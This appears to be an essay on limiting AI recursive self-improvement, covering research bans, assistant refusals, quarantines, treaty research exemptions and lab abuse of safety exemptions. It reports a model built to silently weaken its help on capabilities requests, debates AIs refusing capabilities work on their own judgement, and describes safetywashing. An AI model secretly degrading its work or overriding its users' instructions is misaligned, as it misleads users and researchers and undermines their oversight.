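A law could close the indirect route by forbidding certain research no matter who does it, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft would. Scher and colleagues include the article because AI systems could keep improving through better algorithms and software if only training were limited. A lab could not avoid the restriction by having a person apply the assistant's finding, because the restriction depends on the subject of the research.

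The same feature means the article would also restrict some safety work. If it had been in force in 2017, it would probably have covered learning from human preferences, which was a new way to train models. It might also cover the fix for cheating in the example above. The international body that classifies research could permit such work, but it would have to predict which training methods will mainly improve behaviour and which will also raise ability. That would be hard, as few people in 2017 foresaw ChatGPT.

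Limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on chips, because people can share ideas in conversation. The draft relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, among other means. It also depends on nearly every country taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A national ban on certain research topics, in an otherwise ordinary market, would face a similar problem because foreign labs could publish or use the forbidden findings.

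Because the draft also bans large training runs, Article VIII serves mainly to keep small ones from becoming dangerous. A narrower ban on RSI that let people keep training large models would have to rely much more on a topic restriction.

### Restricting what an assistant will help with

The assistant itself could decline to do capabilities work. Anthropic tried a version of this in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights, went on general release with extra safeguards, including some against using it to develop frontier language models.

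At first Anthropic hid those safeguards from users. According to the original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted the next day (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests about building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems or AI chips. Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt or by using steering vectors or small add-on weights. Users would see no sign of it, whereas the limits on cybersecurity and biology were visible. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

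Researchers objected at once. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert found the visible filters oversensitive but accepted that Anthropic had the right to add them. He saw the hidden limits as the damaging part.

The objection is especially strong for safety research. If an AI secretly weakens its help, a scientist using it to test an alignment method may conclude that the method fails, and she has no way to discover the mistake.

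Anthropic backed down within two days. According to the system card's changelog, requests that trigger the safeguard have gone to an older model since 11 June, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, users see which model answered. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have opted in to the fallback. Showing users when the safeguard triggers is more honest, but it also lets someone determined to evade it learn which wordings get through.

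Even if this safeguard worked perfectly, people could still use an AI's findings to improve its successor. Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch the engineering of large models and allow most AI research, so a study of cheating on coding tasks should pass. Broader classifiers would catch more research that could improve a successor, but they would also block more safety research. Anthropic evidently recognizes this risk, since it also tests whether its models refuse to assist with safety research.

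#### Who is exempt from the refusal?

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up "other AI developers" whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, so its safety argument aligned with its commercial interest.

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and educator, attacked this asymmetry in a thread that Willison reproduced. He argued that the leading lab had kept its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's, so the frontier would advance and power would become more concentrated. A lab that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, he said, should bar itself from using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access. He added that he doesn't want to slow it and would prefer to open it up.

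The criticism of the exemption is sound, because Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos 5 without the restriction, and the system card's examples of internal use include investigating a new steering direction for a model. Howard's remedy is less convincing as a way to slow AI progress. He wrote that under his rule the frontier would, by definition, not advance, but a lab in second place could use the top model to build a better one. The restriction would then apply to the new leader while the next rival caught up. His useful point for a research exemption is that any limit on what assistants may do has to apply to the developer's internal copies as well as its product.

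A more radical version would have AI systems refuse capabilities research on principle. Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* starts from the view that people ought to stop or slow the development of more capable AI but seem likely to fail. Companies plan to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, which might be able to coordinate where people can't, or might have different incentives.

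One forum commenter agreed that AIs should refuse but questioned whether self-interest would lead them to. An AI as good as a top researcher might find ways to become more capable while keeping its character, so it would have less to fear from progress than a model facing replacement. The commenter also guessed that refusals by today's weaker systems wouldn't help much. A lab that controls an assistant's weights can train it to stop refusing, unless a freeze forbids this. Many of the people who want the ban would also worry about an assistant that overrides its users' instructions based on its own judgement of what counts as capabilities work.

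### Quarantining findings until someone reviews them

A lab could let the assistant study any topic but store the results separately. Reviewers would release findings that mainly help oversight and keep the rest from the teams that train large models. This way, nobody has to judge research before its results are known. But even the results may not have helped reviewers in 2017, when the experiments on human preferences used games and simulated robots and gave little hint of what the method would do for language models.

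Companies already withhold findings on similar grounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Reviewers can evidently identify such material and hold it back. But Anthropic chose what to remove and could still use it, and outsiders now have to take METR's main conclusions partly on trust. To support a ban, a quarantine would have to keep the findings from the company's own capabilities teams and use a reviewer the company did not control.

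A quarantine on the AI's findings would leak, because safety researchers will remember the reports they read, and many of them talk to, or later join, the teams that train products. A hint that an approach works may be enough for a skilled engineer to reconstruct it. A quarantine also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research by default.

A fixed delay is easier to administer than a judgement on each finding, but it slows progress less than it seems to. If every result is held for six months, the first model trained after the rule takes effect misses six months of findings. After that, findings reach the production teams at the same rate as before, six months late. A delay permanently slows the pace only when each round of research needs the previous round's results, as when a successor becomes the next assistant.

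The three approaches treat particular findings differently:

| Finding | Article VIII | Refusal, with Fable 5's categories | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pretraining pipeline | Restricted | The assistant declines or a weaker model answers | Held back |
| Learning from human preferences, if it were new | Probably restricted | Probably allowed | Easy to release by mistake |
| Training fix for cheating on coding tasks | Probably restricted for frontier models | Allowed | Hard to decide, since it helps both safety and usefulness |
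| Better auditing tool | Probably allowed | Allowed | Released |

### The case for leaving the route open

None of the three can stop useful capability findings without also stopping some of the fixes safety researchers want. Advocates of tolerance start from this limit. They argue that if people may still train large models, successors will arrive whether or not an AI assistant contributed to them, and that keeping its findings out would leave those successors with faults somebody already knew how to reduce.

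They can also point out that people still make the decision. A team can reject the assistant's method, ask for more tests, or try it on a small model first. The fear behind a ban on RSI is of a process that no one can stop, but here researchers can stop the process by not acting on the assistant's report. If the assistant stays frozen, its help is also limited and doesn't compound.

Opponents can answer that the human decision to apply the AI's findings may be a formality when companies compete. A company that knows its rivals have the same kind of assistant will find it hard to ignore a useful method. The IDAIS statement from Beijing calls for human assistance as well as approval, and a person who only reads a report and presses start provides little assistance.

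The claim that the pace stays human is the weakest part of the case for tolerance, but a law could help make it true. By Greenblatt's formula, keeping the search for better methods below twice its old pace would require people to do at least 28% of the work at the old speed, or half if the company expanded its experiments in proportion. A law can't order researchers to work as slowly as they did in 2023, but it could require steps that take people considerable time, such as having a team repeat the key experiment without the assistant and explain why the method works before anyone uses it in a large model. This would slow the indirect route, and the team might also notice when a method presented as a safety fix was attractive mainly because it added capability.

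## How did research exemptions in weapons and conservation treaties work out?

When a rule requires people to justify a method before using it, its strictness depends on who judges the justification. Governments have faced this problem in treaties on whales, biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear energy and the ozone layer, which all restrict something but still let researchers work with it. The oldest of these exemptions dates from 1946. The treaties differ widely on who grants permission, how much a researcher may have and who checks.

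### Whaling under scientific permits

Article VIII of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) lets any member government give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit", and the killing is then exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the members' joint body, and submit scientific results at least once a year. The whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. A programme can therefore lawfully fund its research by selling meat from the whales it kills.

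For decades governments made little use of the clause. According to *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, a fact sheet from the campaign group WWF, Japan killed 840 whales under special permits in the 31 years before the moratorium on commercial whaling, or about 27 a year. IWC members adopted the moratorium in 1982, setting commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

Japan objected to the ban, which exempted it under the convention's rules, but withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia attributed the withdrawal to the threat of American trade sanctions, according to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment in a case Australia brought against Japan. Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic was 1986–87, and it began a research programme there called JARPA the following season.

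| Seasons | Programme | Planned Antarctic catch per year | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 to 2004–05 | JARPA | 300 minke whales, later 400 (±10%) | 6,816 |
| 2005–06 to 2013–14 | JARPA II | 850 minke whales (±10%), 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks | 3,911 |
| 2014–15 | None | None | 0 |
| 2015–16 to 2018–19 | NEWREP-A | About 333 minke whales | 1,337 |

The totals are sums of the yearly figures in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which include whales killed but lost. The Japanese fleet took 1,941 minke whales in each of the last two commercial seasons, so research whaling was much smaller than the hunt it replaced.

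Japan defended JARPA by saying that the IWC had justified the moratorium by the lack of good data on whale stocks, so it made sense to collect some. Australia pointed to a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Both explanations may be true. Other countries also began issuing permits once the moratorium applied. Iceland killed an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by several campaign groups. The IWC also recorded 69 minke whales killed under South Korean permits in 1986 and 289 under Norwegian permits between 1988 and 1994.

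### The Court's test

Australia sued in May 2010 over Japan's research whaling program, JARPA II, which it called a "guise" for commercial whaling. Japan at first argued that the judges could only check whether it had acted arbitrarily, in bad faith or plainly unreasonably. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted the stricter standard that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

The Court held that whether a state's permit serves research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Under its two-part test, the programme must involve scientific research, and its use of lethal methods must be *for purposes of* that research. To decide the second part, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives. The government that issued the permit had to explain the basis for its decision.

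The judges declined to define scientific research and rejected Australia's four criteria for it, which included peer review and killing only where no other method would work. They did not rank the programme's aims or ask whether its plan was the best one available. They also treated officials' private motives as irrelevant, since a government often has several goals at once. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could sell the meat but could not kill extra whales to raise money.

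JARPA II passed the first part. Its four stated objectives included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food, and scientists collected data systematically. The Court also accepted that researchers could not examine stomach contents or internal organs without killing the animal.

It failed the second part, mostly because of its scale. Japan had roughly doubled the minke sample and justified the increase by its new aim of modelling competition between three species. But by Japan's own calculations, its samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give the information it needed. In seven seasons its ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. If Japan could model the competition without enough data on those two species, it was hard to see why it needed 850 minkes a year.

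The calculation behind the 850 also looked suspicious. Detecting a change over a shorter period requires a larger sample. The plan used 12 years for the two larger species but six for minkes, and Japan gave inconsistent reasons for the six-year period, which its own expert witness called "arbitrary". For most of the measurements, the plan hardly explained its choice of what rate of change to detect, but the choices kept leading to a sample of about 850. The judges thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had chosen the number before working out the science.

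The judges then compared Japan's plan with what happened. Japan took 853 minkes in the first season, but the average was about 450 a year and the 2012–13 catch was 103. A fire on the main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists caused some of the shortfall. Japan replied that smaller catches would still give useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less precision. That answer hurt its case, because it implied that the target was higher than the research required. Japan could not produce any study of whether non-lethal methods might replace some of the killing. One of its papers described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover costs. In 2012 the head of its Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

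The programme had by then killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales in total and did not relate to the programme's objectives. This is the most quoted finding in the case, though it carried less weight than the programme's sample sizes. The Court described the output only as limited. It accepted that the main results should come after the six- and twelve-year periods, and Japan had also given three conference presentations and submitted eight papers to the IWC's scientists.

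On 31 March 2014, the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan must revoke them.

The Court nevertheless found that Japan had followed the procedure. A 1979 IWC rule requires governments to show proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee, and Japan had submitted its plan on time with the required contents. But the Committee can only comment, and when its members disagree it generally adopts no majority view. In 2005, 63 of its scientists refused to review JARPA II because they had not yet finished reviewing JARPA. Nobody with the power to stop the programme examined it until the Court did, more than eight years after the first permit. Japan's ships killed 794 of the 3,911 whales after Australia filed its case.

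### What Japan did next

Japan's ships caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. The government then proposed NEWREP-A, which would take 3,998 minke whales over 12 years. An IWC expert panel concluded that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to *Japan removes whaling from ICJ jurisdiction* (2015), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. Japan did further work on that question and on sample size. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) reported that the Committee saw substantial progress on several of the panel's recommendations. The agency also published a list matching its remedies to the Court's criticisms, and declared the new programme consistent with the judgment.

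No court has tested that claim. On 6 October 2015, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes about research on living marine resources, or about their conservation and exploitation, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The whaling fleet returned to the Antarctic that season.

The planned minke catch had fallen by about 60%, from 850 to 333, but the actual catch changed less. JARPA II killed an average of 435 whales a year over its nine seasons and 199 a year over the last four, while NEWREP-A killed 334 a year. The judgment therefore led to a smaller and better-argued plan, but a higher yearly catch than in JARPA II's last four seasons. The judgment also applied only to JARPA II, and a separate programme in the North Pacific and off Japan's coast killed 196 whales under special permits in 2014.

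In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention, which permits withdrawal with six months' notice. From July 2019 it would stop whaling in the Antarctic and whale commercially in its own waters. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the IWC had failed to reconsider the moratorium by 1990, the deadline in its own rules, and that some members would not accept sustainable whaling whatever the evidence. The first quota was 227 whales for the rest of the year, fewer than the 333 Japan had been taking annually in the Antarctic, according to the Associated Press article *Japan resumes commercial whaling, seen as face-saving end* (2019).

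The moratorium has survived. Only Japan, Norway and Iceland still openly permit whaling (South China Morning Post, *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest*, 2026), and a resolution toward resuming commercial whaling failed in autumn 2026 (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). A defender of Article VIII could argue that the loose exemption kept Japan in the treaty and reporting its catches for three decades, though a critic could answer that Antarctic whaling ended only when Japan no longer needed the exemption.

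### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no separate research clause. Article I forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no numerical limits, each government judges its own justification, and there is no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

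The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. Around the time it signed and ratified the convention, it set up Biopreparat, which outwardly made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000. Under this cover, Biopreparat developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and built factories able to produce agents by the tonne. The cover was plausible because vaccines and biological weapons require much of the same equipment and expertise.

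The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory. The question stayed open until the 1990s, when the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

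Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992, about 17 years after the convention took effect. Alibek moved to the United States the same year.

Members have since agreed to share information about their laboratories every year, but many do not. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. AI companies could make both arguments against inspections of their own laboratories.

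### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, permits toxic chemicals for peaceful and protective purposes as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. The rules are much tighter for the most dangerous agents, which are listed in Schedule 1. These include sarin, VX and ricin, but also a nitrogen mustard that doctors use against some cancers. A country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts "strictly limited" to what those purposes justify. It may never have more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

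The convention also limits where people may make them:

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | The national tonne; vessels of at most 100 litres, and 500 litres together for those over 5 litres | Declaration and inspection |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kilograms a year | Declaration and inspection |
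| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kilograms a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 grams a year each | None under the convention |

The cap on vessel size limits how fast a country could produce chemical weapons if it decided to cheat. The equipment also must not be set up for continuous production, so the country could not simply run its permitted facility day and night. Members must announce transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals 30 days ahead, and chemicals received this way must not be passed on to a third country.

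The drafters chose a cap with little military significance, though a tonne of nerve agent could in principle kill a great many people. A tonne is small compared with the chemical weapons that members declared, which totalled about 72,000 tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed.

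No country is publicly known to have built an arsenal through its declared research facilities. The known violations happened outside the exemption. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors had also found traces of nerve agents at a Syrian research site where the government had declared none. In 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not yet on Schedule 1, and a murder takes so little that a cap of a tonne, or even 100 grams, would not prevent one.

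Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site at short notice. None did in the convention's first 25 years, largely because an accusation has serious consequences and a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

### Research reactors

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not define "peaceful". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not yet exist, and neither contract gave outside inspectors the right to track the fuel.

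A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. CIRUS had a capacity of 40 megawatts, so if it ran 60% of the time it would have made

40 × 365 × 0.6 ≈ 8,800 grams a year

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. India separated plutonium from the fuel in its own plant, and on 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. India announced the test itself, so nobody had to uncover the diversion. It argued that engineers might use such explosions for mining or earthworks, an idea that the United States and the Soviet Union had both explored. Canada had warned India three years earlier that it would not accept such explosions as peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

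Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines require buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose, and to accept safeguards. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA tracks their nuclear material. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country, on request, exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium or comparable material from this tracking, an eighth of the amount needed for a plutonium bomb.

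Inspectors have since had some success with physical evidence. North Korea told them in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one batch, but dust that inspectors wiped from equipment contained plutonium of different ages, which pointed to several batches. Inspectors did worse in Iraq, where they regularly checked the fuel of research reactors while a secret enrichment programme ran partly on the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to remove that fuel between two inspections and make a bomb from it. The war interrupted the work, and inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after a senior official defected.

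The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors wider access. Countries that accept it must also declare some research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to tracking knowledge.

### Laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its members can jointly exempt an "essential use". Under criteria they adopted in 1992, a use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no feasible alternative. Even then, producers must minimise emissions and draw on existing stocks first.

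Laboratories need small amounts of these chemicals, for instance as reference samples for measuring instruments. Requiring each laboratory to apply would have been unreasonable, so in 1994 the members granted a general exemption, with conditions that make it impractical for a factory to buy CFCs for refrigerators this way. The chemicals must be very pure, which makes them expensive. Suppliers must sell them in cylinders smaller than three litres or glass ampoules of at most 10 millilitres, labelled for laboratory use only. Governments report the amounts every year.

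The members first granted the exemption for two years and then kept renewing it. They also removed uses for which substitutes had become available, on the advice of a technical panel. From 2002 the exemption no longer covered testing for oil in water, testing for tar in road materials, or using these chemicals to reveal fingerprints. In 2019 the members made the remaining exemption open-ended, though they can still review it.

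The exemption has caused no known scandal, and one large violation came from manufacturing rather than laboratories. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers had used the gas to make insulating foam.

### The exemptions side by side

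| Exemption | Who grants permission | Quantity cap | Declaration | Inspection | Necessity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | Each government, to its own nationals | None in the treaty | Permits, plans and results | Scientific review without power to refuse | None in the text; the Court required a reasonable scale |
| Biological agents | Each government | None | None at first; now yearly, with gaps | None | Peaceful justification, which each government judges itself |
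| Schedule 1 chemicals | Each government, within treaty limits | One tonne; lower limits for most sites | Yes, above 100 grams a year | Yes | Amount strictly limited to the purpose |
| CIRUS reactor | Supplier, by contract | None | No international one | None by the IAEA | None |
| Nuclear material under IAEA safeguards | Government; the IAEA exempts small amounts | One kilogram for exempt plutonium | Yes | Yes | None on the merit of research |
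| Ozone-depleting chemicals in laboratories | All members jointly | On container size, not on totals | Yearly amounts | None by the treaty body | No feasible alternative |

The two exemptions with the worst records were ones that governments granted themselves without a cap. The CIRUS reactor, which had neither a cap nor international inspection, also failed. Where treaty members set limits together, most cheating has taken place outside the exemption. This helps because a nerve agent at an undeclared site is a violation no matter what its owner says it is for. Japan, by contrast, could defend each whale as a sample, and a court took almost four years to decide the case.

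Six cases can't show that the design of the exemptions caused the difference in outcomes, though. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons so much that it would have broken any treaty it signed. By the 1990s, most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons, and laboratories had substitutes for most uses of CFCs. Companies have much stronger reasons to want better AI than chemists had to want carbon tetrachloride, so the whaling and biological weapons cases may be the better guide to how hard people would try to stretch an AI exemption.

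An international AI ban would have the self-granting problem if it let each country's agency exempt that country's own companies. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers avoids this by having the coalition decide on exemptions. A purely national ban, like the bills in Congress, would put an agency between the government and the companies, but it could not stop other governments from granting exemptions more freely.

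The Court's test is the most useful precedent for judging research by its purpose, because it doesn't require defining safety or determining anyone's intentions. A regulator could ask a lab what it hopes to learn, why it needs so many training runs and such a large model, and whether inference alone would answer the question. Afterwards, the regulator could compare the work with the plan. For Anthropic's August study, for example, it might ask why ten faults needed 1,601 attempts, and the lab could reasonably answer that the agents' methods improved through trial and error. As with the sale of whale meat, the lab could profit from a safety fix that also improved its product, provided the safety question alone justified the scale of the work.

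The regulator would need to be able to refuse a project before it starts or stop it midway, because AI models become obsolete within a year and a review eight years after the first permit would be useless.

### Where software differs

A one-tonne limit on nerve agent is meaningful because the agent is hard to make and its danger is proportional to its amount. Capping the number of copies of a model's weights would be pointless, because copying them costs almost nothing and a thief can take a copy while leaving the original in place. Proposals for AI limit computing power instead, because chips are scarce, as those chemicals are. Such limits weaken as better methods achieve more with the same computing power.

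Several of the violations above came to light through physical evidence, such as a line of anthrax deaths, traces at a Syrian laboratory, plutonium dust, and gas in the air over the Pacific. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but after it ends and someone deletes the logs, it may leave nothing for an inspector to sample. AI has a closer equivalent to the insiders who exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, because a lab's employees know what they trained.

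The third difference concerns what a ban is trying to prevent. The objection to Japan's research was to the killing of whales, which the Court could limit without restricting what scientists learned about them. In AI research, the finding itself can strengthen the next model. A small, well-designed experiment may yield a more powerful method than a wasteful one, and it would pass a test of whether the research was reasonable in scale. Biology has a similar problem, because defensive work on a pathogen can reveal how to make it more dangerous, and the 1972 convention restricts agents and weapons but not what researchers learn from them. The Court also counted a shortage of publications against Japan. The same criterion would favour an AI lab that published a training method its competitors could use.

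## Could a lab use a safety exemption to hide capabilities work?

Research permits kept Japan's whaling fleet working after the moratorium, and a safety exemption could do the same for an AI lab's research teams. Under a broad ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, a company could still use many of its chips to sell access to its existing models. But exempt research would be the only lawful work for the people who train new models, and the only lawful use of any spare chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion, and they lose value even when idle. A company that expected the ban to end would also want to keep its best researchers together, because they would be hard to replace later.

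If a ban covered only recursive self-improvement, people could still do capabilities work without AI, so the exemption would be valuable because it allowed AI assistance. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests how far an honest company would fall behind if its rivals cheated.

### Relabelling, selective questions and stockpiles

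The crudest form of abuse is to relabel capabilities work as safety work. For example, a team that trains agents to finish longer jobs could call this reliability research. The label would not be plainly false, because safety researchers want reliable agents too. The company would also know far more about the project than any official who questioned it.

A company could also choose safety questions whose answers would help it build more capable models. For example, how a weak teacher can train a stronger model and what makes a planted flaw easier or harder for an auditor to find are both real safety questions, but a company short of good training labels would gain much more from answering the first. If it kept choosing such questions, most of its exempt research would soon serve its products. An official who reviewed the projects one at a time would have no reason to refuse any of them, so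 the regulator would have to review the whole portfolio.

Stockpiling means saving data, code and findings for the day the ban ends. Suppose training methods normally become three times as efficient each year, the figure in the treaty draft, and a lab goes on finding improvements at half that pace during a two-year ban. Its private stock of methods would then be worth a factor of

3^(0.5 × 2) = 3

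As soon as the ban ended, a lab that had hidden capabilities findings could train as good a model as its honest rivals with a third of the computation. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about hardware, and uses the term "dry tinder" for computing power that builds up unused during an international agreement and could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Findings are harder to destroy than chips because researchers remember them.

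### Honest drift

Exempt research may often advance capabilities without any deceit. A researcher with two promising safety projects may choose the one that interests the product team, because that team can lend her data and engineers. Her manager sees a safety result that the company can use and funds more work like it. The 2017 work on human preferences led to ChatGPT, and no one had mislabelled the research.

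Drift and abuse can do comparable damage. Let *E* be the share of a company's computing power that goes to exempt research, *d* the part of that research that is really capabilities work, and *s* the benefit to capabilities of honest safety research, compared with spending the same computing power on capabilities directly. Then

effective capabilities share = E × [d + (1 − d)s]

Under the AI Futures Project's assumptions, *E* is 25% and *s* is 0.2. If nobody cheats, the exempt research is worth 5%. A quarter of it would have to be disguised capabilities work to double that to 10%. But if *s* were 0.05, honest research would be worth 1.25%, and the same amount of cheating would raise that to about 7%.

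False labels and drift also need different remedies. An employee can report a false label, but she has nothing to report when research drifts, so someone has to measure what the research did to the models to notice the drift.

### How well can anyone tell the two apart?

The best-known measurement dates from 2024, when Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They scored dozens of language models on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale, and looked for the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models:

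capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here each *z* is a model's standardised score on one benchmark, and a statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weights. This single number accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [m(m² − 1)]

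In this formula, *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could raise either score just by building a more capable model, then present the rise as safety progress. But on a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons, more capable models were less safe because they knew more. A measure of whether models' confidence matched their accuracy was barely correlated with capability, unless the measure also rewarded accuracy.

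A regulator could treat the correlation as a warning sign and scrutinize any project whose measure of success closely tracks capability, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The correlation is calculated across finished models, so it doesn't show the effect of a particular piece of research, and the models of 2024 are long out of date. A project can also aim at a property unrelated to capability and still produce a training method that improves models generally.

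Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 show that whether a safety exemption could hide capabilities work depends heavily on how a lab measures results. Wen and colleagues' April experiment rewarded accuracy, so success at the safety problem was also a gain in capability. Chen and colleagues' August tests screened out methods that clearly damaged general ability, but not methods that improved it. An exemption could require labs to use the same tests to check for gains as well as losses, and to report both.

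Nobody appears to have published a blind trial in which reviewers sort real lab projects into safety and capabilities work, which would be the most direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed telling the public how it allocates its computing power, and said that outside evaluators would monitor figures of this kind. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR's assessment therefore does not verify the division, and an exemption based on shares of computing power would need that verification.

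### What companies report about themselves

An exemption would depend partly on labs' own statements, so their recent reporting on how much AI contributes to their work is useful evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude accounted for a "large majority" of newly merged code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report also said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

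METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

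The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the uncertainty was far larger than the gap. But two was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. She concluded from the public findings that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

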